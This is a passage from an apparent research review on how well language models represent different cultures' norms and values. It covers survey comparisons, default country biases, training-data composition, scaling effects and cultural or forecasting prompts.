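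All four models flattened the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, so two societies one point apart in the survey would typically be less than half a point apart in the estimates. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. They did poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

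Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. People in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Most respondents were students, whose views may differ from those of older people. Telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers raised the correlation between its predictions and their answers only from 0.28 to 0.30, so this doesn't seem to explain the errors.

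Eriksson and colleagues also cite research in which language models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants. A model that estimates one society's norms well can therefore still be poor at estimating how other societies' norms differ.

### How cultures resemble one another

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether language models know patterns across countries, such as neighbours sharing the ingredients of a national dish, and not just the dish itself. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method. The researchers asked eight models the same question about each of 170 countries, in nine domains including food, religion and currency. They recorded the probability a model gave to each possible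 answer, then compared every country's probabilities with every other's.

*Effective rank* counts the distinct patterns in the resulting table of similarities, and the *spectral gap ratio* measures how far countries agree. Currency has many patterns and little agreement, since most countries have their own. Religion has a few patterns that divide countries into blocks. The researchers expected food to have many patterns with clusters of similar countries, but in all eight models it resembled currency, with little agreement between countries.

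That result is weaker than it looks. For the human standard, 80 people ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they too put national dishes near the country-specific end. The two numbers also measure only the overall pattern of answers. If you swapped a model's answers for Peru and Norway, neither number would change, so the test can't detect a model that groups the wrong countries together.

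In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models, which had done well on the structural test, produced better questions about the user and more suitable dish suggestions. The volunteers whose breakfast habits had shaped the simulated users still found the recipes repetitive and shallow. All the tests were in English and used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large commercial systems.

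### Whose culture a model mentions

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from legends to commodity markets, and translated them into 24 languages. Each prompt told the model to choose the location itself. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered the questions, and another model identified the countries in each answer.

The language of the prompt had the largest effect. Countries where that language is official accounted for 43% of mentions from Cohere's Command R and 78% from GPT-4o mini. The share was 31% for prompts in English and 83% for those in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Among all other countries, Japan had the most mentions in five models and the United States in two, and the two countries tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

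Japan's lead depends partly on how the researchers counted. Because English is the language of the United States, they excluded American examples from the comparison for English prompts, but they kept Japanese ones. Across the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan was mentioned 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times, and each country led in 11 languages. Both are still far more prominent than their populations would justify. Japan led on most topics but dropped to third or fourth place on politics and history.

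An earlier paper, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and Xu, 2023), found that models prompted in Arabic favoured Western names and foods over Arab ones. This does not contradict the later finding of a preference for Japan, because the 2023 study compared only Arab with Western items, used older models, and had them choose a word to fit a sentence rather than a country to write about. Naous has since worked on *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of cultural bias in Asian languages.

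People rarely tell a chatbot to choose a country, and without that instruction a model might answer a question about family life in general terms. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages without that instruction, using 44 questions such as what the emergency phone number is. In languages other than English, 50% of replies gave the American answer, although it was correct for the speakers' own countries only 26% of the time. That gap was 24 points overall but only 7 on leisure and culture, so models seem to default to the United States more on laws and institutions than on customs.

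The model often gave a correct local answer and added the American one, but in 6.5% of replies the American answer replaced the local one. For example, one reply to a French question about the signing of the constitution gave the date for the US Constitution.

Eriksson and colleagues found another American default when they asked for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The ratings matched Americans' own survey answers less well, with the United States ranking only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

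### When the concentration appears

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models before and after post-training to find out which stage of training is responsible. The post-trained versions usually named more countries, but a larger share of their mentions went to the United States and Japan. Mentions became less evenly spread across countries in seven of the eight models.

The developers of OLMo, a family of fully open models, also publish versions from partway through post-training. Most of the narrowing in these models' answers happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from sample responses, before any training on preferences. Later steps did little to reverse it. RLHF can also narrow a model's answers, but here the people who wrote or selected the sample responses may have had more influence than the raters. The comparison used only English, and completing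 a sentence, as a pretrained model does, is a somewhat different task from answering a question, as an assistant does.

Mor-Lan and colleagues likewise found that post-training made models lean more toward American answers, but their measure exaggerates the change. It counts a reply as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it, and post-trained models list more answers. For example, a reply in Spanish that gave the emergency number for every country with many Spanish speakers, including the United States, would count as American even though it didn't favor the United States. Across the models, the increase in the number of answers had a 0.95 correlation with the increase in American lean.

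### Culture is not trivia

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) object to treating culture as a list of facts about nations. People create culture as they interact, so it changes over time and differs within a country, whereas a benchmark fixes one answer for everyone. For CulturalBench, for example, Chiu and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five people agreed, cutting more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. This makes the scoring reliable, but it removes many of the customs that people in a country disagree about, and those matter most for pluralism.

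Zhou and colleagues also argue that a program that collects cultural facts from online discussion can learn only stereotypes. When people write that Midwesterners call fizzy drinks "pop", a model can learn from the text that the word is associated with the region, but not how many Midwesterners use it. This objection is strong against facts gathered from the web and weaker against Eriksson and colleagues' survey, which asked people to judge behaviour themselves. It hardly applies to emergency phone numbers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this research would do better to aim at *localization*, adapting a product to local use, than at cultural understanding.

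*Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) recommends testing whether a system can recognise that customs vary and whether it can clear up misunderstandings with the user. A model with these skills could ask a Moroccan user about her family's habits instead of relying on an average.

High scores on factual tests are weak evidence that a model reflects local norms. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro belong to the group of commercial models that did well on Global PIQA, yet both understated differences in everyday norms by more than half. Default examples are even weaker evidence of a model's values, since a model can use Japan as its example of family life and still give advice that few Japanese parents would recognise.

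A model that knows a norm may not take it into account when giving advice. It might know that nearly everyone in China thinks children should care for ailing parents, and still advise a woman in Chengdu as though she had no such duty. Low scores on tests of cultural knowledge are more informative than high ones, because a model that can't tell Algerian norms from Saudi ones can't represent either country faithfully, even when a user asks it to.

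## Studies of training data: does more data or a larger model help?

A model that confuses Algerian norms with Saudi ones could be trained on more text from Algeria, or made larger so that it can learn more from the same text. AI companies already do both to improve their products, so if either worked well enough, cultural alignment would improve without special effort. Alignment does seem to improve this way in models' knowledge of many cultures, but much less in the outlook they express by default.

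### Why frequent text has more influence

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word by reducing the total

loss = −Σ log P(next word | preceding text)

Every word in the training text counts equally in this sum, regardless of who wrote it or how many people agree with the writer. Someone who posts a thousand comments has about a thousand times the influence of someone who posts one, and people who never write online have none.

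Suppose one group of people wrote 90% of the passages that give an opinion on ageing parents, and 20% of its passages describe care as a duty. Another group wrote the remaining 10%, and 90% of its passages describe care as a duty. If nothing in the preceding text indicates which group is writing, the probability of "duty" that minimises the loss is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%

The answer would still be 27% if the group that wrote less had ten times as many members.

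When the preceding text identifies a group, for example by naming a place, the model can learn a separate probability for that group. But it learns that probability from whatever text mentions the place. If local people write little online, much of that text may come from travellers, journalists and aid agencies, in which case the model learns how outsiders describe the place.

### The languages of the web

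Common Crawl is a large public web archive that OpenAI filtered for GPT-3's training data. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). Many languages have far smaller shares; *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports 0.009% for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

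*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the share of Common Crawl's pages in each language with the share of the world's people who speak it. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
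| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Japanese has about 22 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models stayed closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, and the abundance of text in German, English and Japanese may be part of the reason. Abundance can't be the whole reason, because Russian is also over-represented and models' default answers are not especially Russian.

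These shares are only a rough guide to whose views a model learns. They count pages, not words, and developers filter the pages before training. People also write in languages other than their own. Tagalog's share is 0.010%, which *M-GATE* attributes to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Filipinos therefore write more of the web than that figure suggests, but their outlook is harder for a model to separate out because they share English with Americans.

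### Ten times more of the same

A corpus of one billion pages with the proportions given above would have about 406 million pages in English, 6.5 million in Arabic and 90,000 in Khmer. A corpus ten times as large with the same proportions would have about 4.06 billion, 65 million and 900,000. English pages would outnumber Khmer pages by about 4,500 to one in both. The 27% in the example about ageing parents would also stay the same, because it depends only on the proportions.

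The larger corpus does contain more examples. If one Khmer page in 10,000 describes a particular wedding custom, the smaller corpus has nine descriptions of it and the larger one has 90. A model may need more than nine to learn the custom reliably, and 90 may well be enough. More data of the same kind can therefore teach a model about a rare culture without making that culture's outlook more common in its default answers. Commercial models roughly fit this pattern, as they know many local facts but still lean Western.

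Developers can also change the proportions, for instance by repeating every Khmer page ten times. That would raise Khmer's share to about 0.09%, but the model would still have only nine different descriptions of the wedding custom. New text would help more, and researchers are collecting it. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) presents what was then by far the largest public multilingual data set, with a non-English part two to three times the size of those in two widely used predecessors. It is still very uneven. Some European languages in it have about a billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), while others have hundreds of billions.

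According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the share of web pages with AI-written or AI-edited text has grown faster in English than in other languages, by 3 percentage points a year at first and by 6 more recently. A developer who adds recent English pages to the training data is therefore partly adding the output of existing models, with whatever bias that output has. Johnson and colleagues feared this kind of feedback loop, but a count of AI-written pages doesn't show how much those pages change later models.

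Developers also need data other than web text. Persian has slightly more web pages than Arabic, and one Persian corpus contains 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues found a shortage of Persian preference data. Developers need this data for RLHF, and they would not learn which replies Persian speakers prefer by collecting more web pages.

### How much cultural content each stage contains

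Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for cultural content at each stage of training. The team, from the AI company Cohere's research arm, used a Cohere model to tag 5.6 million items from ten public data sets. The tags record whether an item has cultural content, what kind it is, and the item's subject, language and the place it concerns. Both a question about a Nepalese festival and a user's complaint about Brexit count as cultural.

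| Data set | Use | Items tagged | With cultural content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65 |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 1.5 million | 12 |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 62,000 | 18 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions from a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68 |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI | 2.9 million | 24 |

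The share rises from 12% in the instruction data to 18% in the preference data, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. These are separate public data sets, and may not be what any one model learned from. Companies that keep their training data secret may use a different mixture.

The pretraining figure is probably too high for the web as a whole. The researchers sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so English made up only about 12% of the sample. They also tagged whole documents for pretraining but only the prompts for post-training, assuming that a cultural prompt leads to a cultural response. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. A prompt such as "What should I cook tonight?" might count as non-cultural even if every response recommends pasta.

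Sahu and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the growing emphasis on technical subjects. Maths makes up 42% of the instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data. But their breakdown by subject suggests that the mix of subjects explains only a minor part of the difference between pretraining and instruction data. If the instruction data had the same mix as the pretraining sample, its cultural share would rise only from 12% to about 26%. The share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, 88% of web documents had cultural content, compared with 49% of instruction prompts. Some of that difference may arise because the documents are long and the prompts are short.

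The conversations in ShareLM are a fairer comparison, because there too the team tagged only what users wrote. Cultural content appeared in 24% of them, twice the share in the instruction data. People therefore seem to raise cultural matters more often than this training data prepares a model to handle.

Human taggers often disagreed about what counts as cultural. When three people tagged the same items, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The difference between 12% and 18% is therefore not very meaningful, but disagreements about borderline cases could hardly explain the gap between 65% and 0.8%.

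Items tagged as cultural also don't necessarily contain information about values. The model tagged about 95% of translation requests as cultural, including one to translate a title about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. A language model trained on that request would learn nothing about Brazilians' values, such as what they think they owe their parents.

The study measures opportunities to learn, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much cultural knowledge later training overwrites. But their findings fit those of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, who found that OLMo's examples narrowed towards a few countries mostly during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo's developers also made Dolci, so a shortage of cultural prompts may have contributed to that narrowing.

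### Adding languages and labels

To see what more languages contribute, Sahu and colleagues added the languages in each data set one at a time, starting with English and ending with the smallest. The number of different places in the data kept growing, but the share of cultural content levelled off. The way people created a data set mattered more. Members of a multilingual community wrote the Aya prompts themselves, and 68% of those prompts had cultural content. Translating an English maths problem into Swahili, by contrast, adds a language but no information about East Africa.

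Text in a single language can cover some countries far more than others. Of the Spanish-language items in the pretraining sample that had cultural content and an identified place, 32% concerned Spain, 13% Mexico and 4% Chile, although Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain. A model trained on such text will learn more about customs in Spain than in Chile, however much of the text it is given.

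Frequent mentions of a place don't guarantee that it influences a model's values. India was the place mentioned most often in both the pretraining and instruction data, but models' default answers are not notably Indian. A web page can describe an Indian festival without expressing an opinion that most Indians hold.

The researchers also used their tags to select training data. They further trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual assistant with 3.35 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a model), on only the cultural items from a translated version of Dolci. Its score on the NormAd etiquette test rose by 0.2 points, but its scores fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD's everyday facts and by 5 points in maths. Filtering a general data set may be a poor way to find good cultural material, since earlier studies got better results with data that people had collected for the purpose.

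Keeping all the data and adding the tags as labels worked better. The team started from Tiny Aya's pretrained version and attached the labels to the prompts and the sample responses. They left the labels off half of the prompts so that the model had to learn to produce the labels itself before answering. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd and from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. On BLEnD, it fell from 30% to 29%.

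This pattern makes sense because a label can help a model recognise that the answer to a question depends on the place and use what it has learned, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as when Moroccans usually have dinner. The gain on BBQ is less impressive given that the released version of Tiny Aya, which was trained more extensively, scored 67%.

### Better language skills, closer values?

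Training a model on more Danish text usually improves its Danish. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether it also makes the model's answers more like those of Danes. They studied three sizes of Google's Gemma, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Their prompts, written in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, named no country and asked each model to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic and to write down the replies.

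GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against, which gave the share in favour of each topic. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these shares with the joint data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The correlation is 1 if a model ranks the topics by popularity in the same order as the population does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

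They analysed the results with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others constant. In simplified form,

alignment = model's baseline + 0.62 × consistency + slope × language ability

Language ability is a model's average score on benchmarks in the language, and consistency is how closely its answers match when researchers repeat the question. Each combination of model family and language has its own slope, so the effect of language ability can differ between Dutch and Portuguese.

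For Gemma, the slope was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it was 0.11 in English, 0.09 in Portuguese, 0.01 in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch, and only the English and Dutch figures were statistically significant. In a later version of the study, Rystrøm and colleagues added OLMo and again found no consistent relationship across the model families.

The results are good evidence that cultural alignment does not reliably improve with language ability. They don't show that better Dutch makes a model's values less Dutch, because each OpenAI slope rests on only three models, which also differ in age and post-training, and GPT-4o matched Dutch opinion noticeably better than its predecessor. Even the best matches had a correlation of only about 0.4. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local opinion in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese.

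Consistency predicted alignment better than language ability did, but some of that link is purely statistical. Random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything else, roughly according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √consistency

If a model's typical attitudes correlate with Danish opinion at 0.6 but its repeated answers correlate with one another at only 0.25, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.30. If consistency rises to 0.64, they will observe 0.6 × √0.64 = 0.48. The model appears better aligned even though its typical attitudes haven't changed. Larger models may score higher on cultural tests partly for this reason.

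### Larger models on proverbs and hateful comments

*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested 14 open models on proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. In each question, the model reads a short modern story and picks which of four proverbs fits it. In one story, a maths teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the right answer is a Japanese proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. The table gives the results for some of the models, where guessing would score 25%.

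| Model | Parameters (billions) | Arabic (%) | Amharic (%) | Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 | 44.7 | 29.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 | 65.5 | 28.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 89.0 |
| Aya 23 | 8 | 44.4 | 25.1 | 62.0 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 | 53.5 | 25.4 | 76.0 |

Larger models did much better in Arabic and Japanese, though the gains in Arabic shrank as the models grew. Increasing Qwen from 8 to 32 billion parameters added only 1.9 points. Aya Expanse beat the older Aya 23 by 9.1 points at the same size, and Haj Ahmed and Grissom credit its improved multilingual training.

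In Amharic, most models hardly improved with size, although Gemma gained 13.5 points between its 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. The models' mistakes in Arabic tended to be proverbs with a related meaning, but in Amharic they were spread almost evenly over the three wrong options, as they would be if the models were guessing. The models probably didn't understand the Amharic stories well enough for their knowledge of proverbs to matter.

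The Japanese test had only 100 questions, and another language model wrote the stories in all three languages. Haj Ahmed and Grissom tested no model above 35 billion parameters, so their results are limited evidence about the largest commercial models. Also, proverbs test a model's knowledge rather than its default outlook.

A larger model can even do worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, tested how well two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, spot hateful or offensive comments in Arabic and racist or threatening ones in Bengali. They also tried a prompt that tells the model to consider the cultural context. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses harmful comments or flags harmless ones.

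| Language | 8B | 8B with prompt | 70B | 70B with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 18.2 |

In Arabic, the prompt raised the small model's score by 25 points without any new training, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed. The prompt added only 2 points to the large model's score. Part of the large model's apparent advantage in knowledge may therefore be a greater tendency to use that knowledge without such a prompt.

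In Bengali, the larger model was worse at moderating comments, and with the prompt it failed to identify a single threat correctly. Size may not be the cause, because the 70-billion-parameter model also comes from a later Llama release with different post-training. In addition, only 5% to 7% of the Bengali comments were racist or threatening, so F1 is sensitive to how readily a model flags a comment.

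### Which limits can scale ease?

When a model fails because it was trained on too little text in a language, more data and larger models can help a great deal. The best commercial models do well on Global PIQA's translated questions in Lingala, a language with little digital text. Companies don't disclose enough to tell how much of this came from more text and how much from larger models, which can apply what they learn in one language to another. Even the best model did little better than guessing in Ekpeye, and crawling more of the web can't help when the text hasn't been written.

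Some existing pages are hard to find. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and began asking speakers of other languages to submit the addresses of sites they know. Common Crawl says it also helped release a test for language-identification software in early 2026, covering 109 languages. Better identification should help it decide which pages to collect.

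Skewed text is a harder problem because adding more of it makes a model's estimate more precise without correcting it. In Chile, 24% of survey respondents strongly agreed that children must care for ailing parents. Suppose that only 15% of the Chileans who write about this online strongly agree. The random error in a share p estimated from n texts is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.1 percentage points for 1,000 texts and 0.4 points for 10,000. The nine-point gap between the online writers and the survey respondents remains however many texts the developer adds.

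In some languages, governments supply a large part of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual corpus for training models. The share was 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 6.8% in Khmer, mostly from outlets under state control. It was only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have far more text from other sources. The Chinese figure leaves out official text that other sites reprint, which may be why Waight and colleagues found a larger share in a different corpus. More independent writing would dilute the official view, but it may not exist where people can't publish freely.

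Developers' filters can add to the skew. *Apertus* (2025) reports that, for 20 widely used languages, the open model's developers kept only the top-quality 10% or 33% of documents from FineWeb-2. Ziems and colleagues point out that the definition of quality reflects the values of the people who build the filter. A filter that selects for encyclopaedic prose, for example, would remove much of the everyday writing in which people discuss their families. Applying that filter to ten times as many pages would produce the same skew.

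A model may also have learned the right information but not use it by default. The Arabic results suggest that larger models need less prompting to use what they have learned, so a larger model can help when the question contains a clue, such as the name of a country. Without a clue, a larger model can do little to help, even if it has learned a lot about each country's customs.

More and better text from Chile could give a model a more accurate estimate of how Chileans divide over care for parents, but it would not settle their disagreement or determine which kind of pluralism the model should aim for. Training a larger model on the same text would not determine this either.

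## Prompting experiments: asking a model to answer for a named country or group

A model may have learned a lot about Chile and still give a Chilean user its default answer. The simplest way to use that knowledge is *cultural prompting*, which means naming a country or culture in the prompt so that the model adapts its answer. It needs no new training, and users can do it themselves.

Tao and colleagues tested this kind of prompt on five OpenAI models, using the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked each model the ten map questions again for each of 107 countries and territories, with openings such as "You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan". The average distance between a model and a country on the map fell only slightly for GPT-3, from 2.39 to 2.11 map units, but fell from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4. Naming the country brought the answers closer to the survey results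 for 78% of countries with GPT-4, 81% with GPT-4 Turbo and 71% with GPT-4o.

Prompting made the match worse for the remaining countries, and much worse for some. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. When a model's default answers already match a country, almost any change is for the worse, but a rise this large means that GPT-4o portrayed Finns much less accurately when asked to answer for Finland than it did by default. Khan and colleagues, who found steering by prompt unreliable, also used models of that generation.

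### Forty countries on the map

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp tested four newer models on 40 countries. They used a *forecasting prompt*, an instruction to predict how people from a stated group would answer. For example, a model was given the words "Consider adults living in Argentina", followed by a survey question, and estimated the share of those adults who would choose each option. The researchers repeated every question ten times, averaged the estimates, and placed the results on their own version of the map. This map uses larger units than Tao and colleagues' map, so the distances in the two studies are not comparable. On the new map, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

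| Model | Average distance from the latest survey, no country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Placing every country at the centre, which requires no knowledge of individual countries, gives a baseline error of about 0.40. All four models did worse than this when the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults". When the prompt named the country, their errors fell to between 40% and 60% of the baseline.

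Three of the four models still leaned slightly towards self-expression, as usual, placing countries too far in that direction by 0.04 units for Claude and 0.12 for Qwen. Claude also made countries too alike on the traditional-secular axis, where its estimates had only 65% of the real spread.

Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. A shortage of text can hardly explain the result for Japan, since Japanese has more web pages per speaker than English. Some of the good results are also based on incomplete data. Egypt's position leaves out abortion, homosexuality and the importance of God, because too few Egyptians had answered those questions in every survey. Nine of the 40 countries lack at least one of the map's components.

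### Countries that changed

Most of these countries have moved on the map since 2000, and the second half of the study tested whether the models' answers reflect that. For the 36 countries with clear movement, Daryani and colleagues prompted each model without naming a year and found the past survey that best matched its predictions. That survey was older than the latest one by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude.

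These lags probably exaggerate how dated the models are. No survey is later than the latest one, so a prediction can only err towards earlier surveys, and any random error counts as lag. Each country had three or four surveys. A model that matched one of them at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind on average, compared with measured lags of 0.7 to 1.0 surveys. But the predictions were not random, since averaged over all 36 countries, every model fitted the latest survey best and older surveys steadily worse.

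Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed the average error by less than 0.01 units. To measure change over time, the researchers named each past survey year in turn and traced the path that a model predicted for the country. Ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, had moved steadily in one direction. The models predicted the right direction for them but too little movement. The typical prediction covered 45% of the actual distance for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for Qwen. For four countries that had barely changed, such as Russia and Colombia, all the models predicted too much movement.

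A model could achieve this result by assuming that every country is moving towards secular and self-expression values. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's predicted changes across periods, so that its prediction for 2005 to 2012, for example, was compared with the real change for 2012 to 2017. If a model captures when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis, and Qwen passed in none.

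Six countries had reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and country met this standard. For Zimbabwe, Claude's path turned almost straight back at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance. A student who asks one of these models how Zimbabwean values have changed may well be told that they modernised steadily, which the surveys contradict.

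### Four ways to mention a country

Tao and colleagues told models to play a person, while Daryani and colleagues asked for a prediction. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. They framed each question in four ways: changing only the language, stating the user's country, telling the model to answer as if it were a person with stated traits (a *persona prompt*), and asking for a forecast.

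They took the model's answer to the plain English question as its default, and measured the gain from each framing as

gain = d(default answer, people's answers) − d(new answer, people's answers)

The distance d ranges from 0 to 1. It is the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and the total variation distance for the rest. The table gives GPT-5.4's results, averaged over countries and questions. The wording is the English version.

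| Framing | Added to the question | Shift from default | Remaining distance from people | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | Nothing | 0.137 | 0.341 | −0.005 |
| User's country | "I am from Egypt." | 0.166 | 0.336 | 0.007 |
| Persona | "Answer as if you are from Egypt." | 0.193 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| Forecast | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.073 |

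Changing the language moved the answers without bringing them closer to anyone. Forecasting cut the distance by about a fifth.

No prompt could have brought the distance to zero, because the model had to pick a single option while people's answers are spread over several. For the Chilean answers about caring for ailing parents, the best single reply is "agree", and its distance from the Chilean distribution is still 0.19. A good part of the remaining 0.270 may therefore be unavoidable with this design. Daryani and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for percentages.

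Forecasting was also the best framing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a gain of 0.075, and for Qwen3-235B, with a gain of 0.034. But Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gains from the three framings that mentioned a country were almost equal, at 0.018 or 0.019.

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that a forecasting prompt turns the task into a question of fact, such as "How would someone from Egypt answer?", which a model can answer without endorsing the reply. With a persona prompt, the model has to express the opinion itself, so its training to be a polite, even-handed assistant probably affects the answer more. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and Claude's results don't fit it especially well.

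The gains were largest where a country clearly differs from the models' default answers. With forecasting, GPT-5.4 gained an average of 0.114 in the three Arabic-speaking countries, but only 0.025 in the United States and 0.010 in Great Britain. Qwen's forecasts for the latter two countries were worse than its default answers. As with GPT-4o and Finland, the model needed to adjust its defaults only slightly and selectively, but it did so poorly.

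Results also varied by topic, with GPT-5.4 gaining 0.187 on religion and science and 0.111 on work and economic fairness. All four models adjusted easily for religiosity but had much more trouble with trust in institutions, the fairness of elections, and what people consider essential to democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. A general impression of a country as religious or traditional helps predict how its people rate the importance of God, but it is little help in predicting whether they trust the courts.

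### Predicting, impersonating and serving

A good forecast for Chile on parental care would match the share of Chileans who gave each answer in the survey. When the model instead plays a single Chilean, it can reasonably answer that children owe their parents nothing, since some Chileans think so. That answer would be wrong only if the persona's other answers made no sense alongside it, or if a thousand such personas didn't divide roughly as Chileans do.

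Serving a user from Chile is a different task. She has an opinion about parental care and may want to know what a nursing home costs. The model might use her nationality to work out which laws and services apply to her, but nationality is weak evidence of her values. Similarly, a user who says "I am from Egypt" is not asking for a typical Egyptian opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues ended every prompt by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option closest to "your view", so a model that ignored the user's country had arguably followed instructions. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.007 in this framing is therefore not clearly a failure.

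The strong results for forecasting are therefore weak evidence about advice, which researchers have studied less. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models judged the same signs of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English. Naming a culture also changed the assessments, in ways that depended on the model. A user can't know in advance whether mentioning her background will make such advice better, worse or just different.

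### Stereotypes and lost variety

Another risk of personas is that a model may imitate what outsiders say about a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and other people answered while imitating them. The researchers then told four models, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each identity, and used six measures to compare the models' replies with those of the members and the imitators.

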